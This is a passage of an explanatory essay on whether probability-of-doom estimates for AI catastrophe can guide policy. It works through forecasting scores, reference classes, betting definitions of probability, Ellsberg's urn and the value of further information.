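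In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast on the resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is good evidence that averaging cancels individual mistakes. But averaging can't remove a shared mistake, and almost all the forecasters underestimated AI.

### Why two critics want governments to ignore the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against using such figures in policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three things a forecaster could offer a sceptic to justify a number: past cases, a tested theory and a good track record.

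An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class, meaning the records of similar drivers. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

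A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate from physics how large an impact would have to be to do that. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns are how technology and governments will develop.

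The remaining possible support for these estimates is the forecaster's track record. Forecasting competitions often use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and does not happen. A forecaster who said 1% scores −0.01, and one who said one in a million scores almost exactly zero. The forecaster who said 1% can make up for three such losses by saying 62% instead of 60% about one ordinary event that does happen. A forecaster can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still score better than one who estimates them accurately.

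Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that the other would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, most of which aren't rare, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. About a thousand would be enough if an evaluator looked only at events that the cautious forecaster rated at 1%. The forecaster would expect ten of those events to happen, but only about five would. Track records can therefore expose exaggerated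 fears of floods or factory fires, which happen often enough to provide plenty of cases. But extinction can happen at most once, and someone who is good at judging floods may be bad at judging AI, so the lack of a reference class remains the main problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Forecasters who are unsure also have a reason to overestimate, because assigning zero probability to an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them out of their essay, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is at least one good reason to think the figures may be too low.

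Their political argument does not depend on whether the estimates are too high or too low. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "several experts feel that it is about 10%" is a poor one. This argument is persuasive against a ban on publishing model weights, which would certainly burden many people, but less so against a duty to report accidents, which a government could justify from incidents that have already happened.

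### The case for using numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus and formerly at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Words are worse than numbers because readers can interpret them differently, as they could Anthropic's "very unlikely". Similarly, in September 2026 the influential AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

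Hickman also defended forecasts of events without a clear reference class. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, while *Foreign Policy* was telling readers that Russia probably wouldn't invade. The forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. This is good evidence that a crowd can keep updating a useful estimate as conflicting news comes in. But invasions have happened many times, and the forecasters could follow troop movements and learn the answer within weeks.

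In one example, two people disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. The sceptic puts it at one in a million and the worrier at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, so they have an event to watch for. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%.

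The sceptic's numbers are also inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention this, and it probably wasn't deliberate, but it strengthens her case. Nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and the attack "unlikely".

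### Bets, urns and what a probability is

The deeper defence of such numbers is that people's choices reveal them, a view Friedman shared. In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it happens. If their prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can make them lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who sells a ticket on rain tomorrow for 0.10 and a ticket on no rain for 0.80 collects 0.90 but must pay out 1 whether or not it rains.

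In 1954 Leonard Savage, who had earlier proposed minimax regret, extended this from bets to choices in general. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if they assigned a definite probability to every event and maximised expected value, where value is how much they care about each outcome. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both give the same result. On this view, a government that declines to restrict AI acts as if p(doom) were low, even if no minister has given an estimate.

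Bets on extinction work badly because nobody could collect if it happened. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If money were worth the same now and later, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of doom. But the deal is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with high-interest credit card debt might accept it without fearing AI, so accepting the bet does not show how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is.

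A fuller version of Ellsberg's urn example, from 1961, shows a more general difficulty. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is a winning colour.

| Bet | Winning colours | Balls that win |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Red | 30 |
| **B** | Black | 0 to 60 |
| **C** | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| **D** | Black or yellow | 60 |

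Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No single probability for black can explain both choices, because preferring A to B implies that black is less likely than red, and preferring D to C implies that it is more likely. The two choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since yellow loses in both A and B and wins in both C and D. These people seem to be avoiding bets whose chances they don't know.

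Savage's followers regard the preference for known chances as a mistake that people should correct once they see it, as they would an error in arithmetic. Others think the preference is reasonable, and compare options over a range of probabilities, as in the compromise between expected cost and maximin. The disagreement matters for p(doom) because the same figure can rest on very different evidence. An asteroid expert might get 3% from a long record of impacts, while an AI expert might give 3% as the middle of a range from 0.1% to 30%. A strict Bayesian who has to make a single final choice must treat the two hazards the same way, but someone who shares Ellsberg's view can treat them differently.

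But even a strict Bayesian has a reason to care what is behind the number if there is time to learn more. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. If the probability of the loss is known to be 3%, the expected loss is 3, so the precaution isn't worth buying and neither is more research. Now suppose that there are nine chances in ten that the true probability is 0.1%, and one in ten that it is 29.1%. The average is still 3%. But if a study could show which it was, the government would buy the precaution only in the dangerous case, and its expected cost would be

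$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.59$$

The study would be worth up to 2.41 units, almost half the cost of the precaution. A single figure of 3% does not show this. The Bayesian argument is therefore a good reason to act consistently, but it does not support the particular number, because a person can be perfectly consistent and still be far from the truth.

### Unreliable numbers don't reassure

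If nobody can justify a 10% probability of doom, an estimate of 0.01% is equally unjustified. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to forgetting this when they conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, partly because restrictions would probably increase the danger of extinction. A reader of their essay objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident about the effect of restrictions too. They also recommend policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the danger is high.

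Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor joke in passing that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies a standard of about 0.015%. They don't claim to know that the true figure is that low, but their joke shows how hard it is to discuss the subject without using numbers like these.

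A government that rejects all the estimates therefore still has to make a decision, and it has no default answer. It can place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, or on those who want to build the technology, as aviation regulators do. It has to defend that choice on grounds of fairness and which error is worse, because the lack of a good estimate doesn't settle it.

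### What one figure can contain

Two people can give the same p(doom) and believe quite different things. The figures here are invented.

| Part of the estimate | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by a route someone has described | 7% | 1% |
| People survive but permanently lose control | 1% | 8% |
| Extinction by a route nobody has described | 2% | 1% |
| **Total** | **10%** | **10%** |

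The top row is uncertainty in Stirling's strict sense. The outcome is clear, and the 7% or 1% rests on judgement.

The middle row adds ambiguity because people disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule would count as doom if everyone stayed healthy and free to do as they liked. If doom means only extinction, the first person's total falls to 9% and the second's to 2%, though neither has learned anything new about AI.

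The routes in the bottom row fall under ignorance. A forecaster can add two percentage points to an estimate for the unknown, which is wiser than assuming there will be no surprises. But that figure comes from general experience, such as how often new technologies surprise people, and no argument about a particular route can test it.

The two people should also respond differently to news. If researchers found a reliable way to stop engineered pandemics, the first person's estimate might drop from 10% to 6%, while the second's might hardly change. Anyone who followed only the totals would think the first person had been persuaded and the second was stubborn.

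### Which uses survive

A probability-of-doom estimate is a reasonably good way to state an opinion if the speaker gives the outcome, the deadline and any conditions. Hubinger's post included the first two, which is more than most estimates include. His estimate is good evidence that a well-informed person is seriously worried, but it is not evidence of danger beyond his reasons for it. Agreement from ten colleagues who had read the same research would add little.

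A single number can also settle a decision when every defensible estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 units and a precaution removes a tenth of the danger. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking at any p(doom) above 0.01%, so the three experts at 0.1%, 3% and 30% should all support it. If it costs 500, it is worth taking only above 5%. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates, 11%, is above that threshold, but the geometric mean of their odds, equivalent to 2.3%, is below it. The policy would then depend on the method of averaging, and a government shouldn't claim that the experts had settled it.

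For the same reason, p(doom) estimates can't show that a company meets a strict limit on risk. A regulator that allowed a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would need to distinguish it from a one-in-a-thousand chance, and no survey or forecasting tournament can make that distinction for AI. The estimates also can't be used to set an insurance premium or a tax, or to rank AI precisely against nuclear war and pandemics.

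Forecasts are more useful when they lead to questions that later events can settle. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find earlier events that would change their minds about the danger, and collected 75 questions. But such events may not change people's estimates much. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people whose views on AI differed sharply. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring their estimates closer, but expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

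Asking the same people the same question again is also useful. If the LEAP experts' median for 2050 rose from 2% to 6% within a year, the level would still be doubtful, but the rise would show that something had alarmed them, and their written reasons might explain what. Comparing one panel's 2% with another's 6% is much less informative.

Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulation. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners had not considered that people would want that power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, ministers who agreed on a p(doom) of 3% would still not know whether to protect laboratories, power grids or their own control over government departments.

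Choosing a policy also requires an estimate of how much it would change the probability of doom. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect it. Forecasters may likewise give a low p(doom) because they expect governments and companies to work hard on safety, or a high one because they don't. It would help to ask each forecaster for p(doom) with and without a given policy. Comparing the two estimates should cancel some of the forecaster's general optimism or pessimism, but it wouldn't remove a mistake about how the policy works. The institute has begun to ask AI models for forecasts of this kind.
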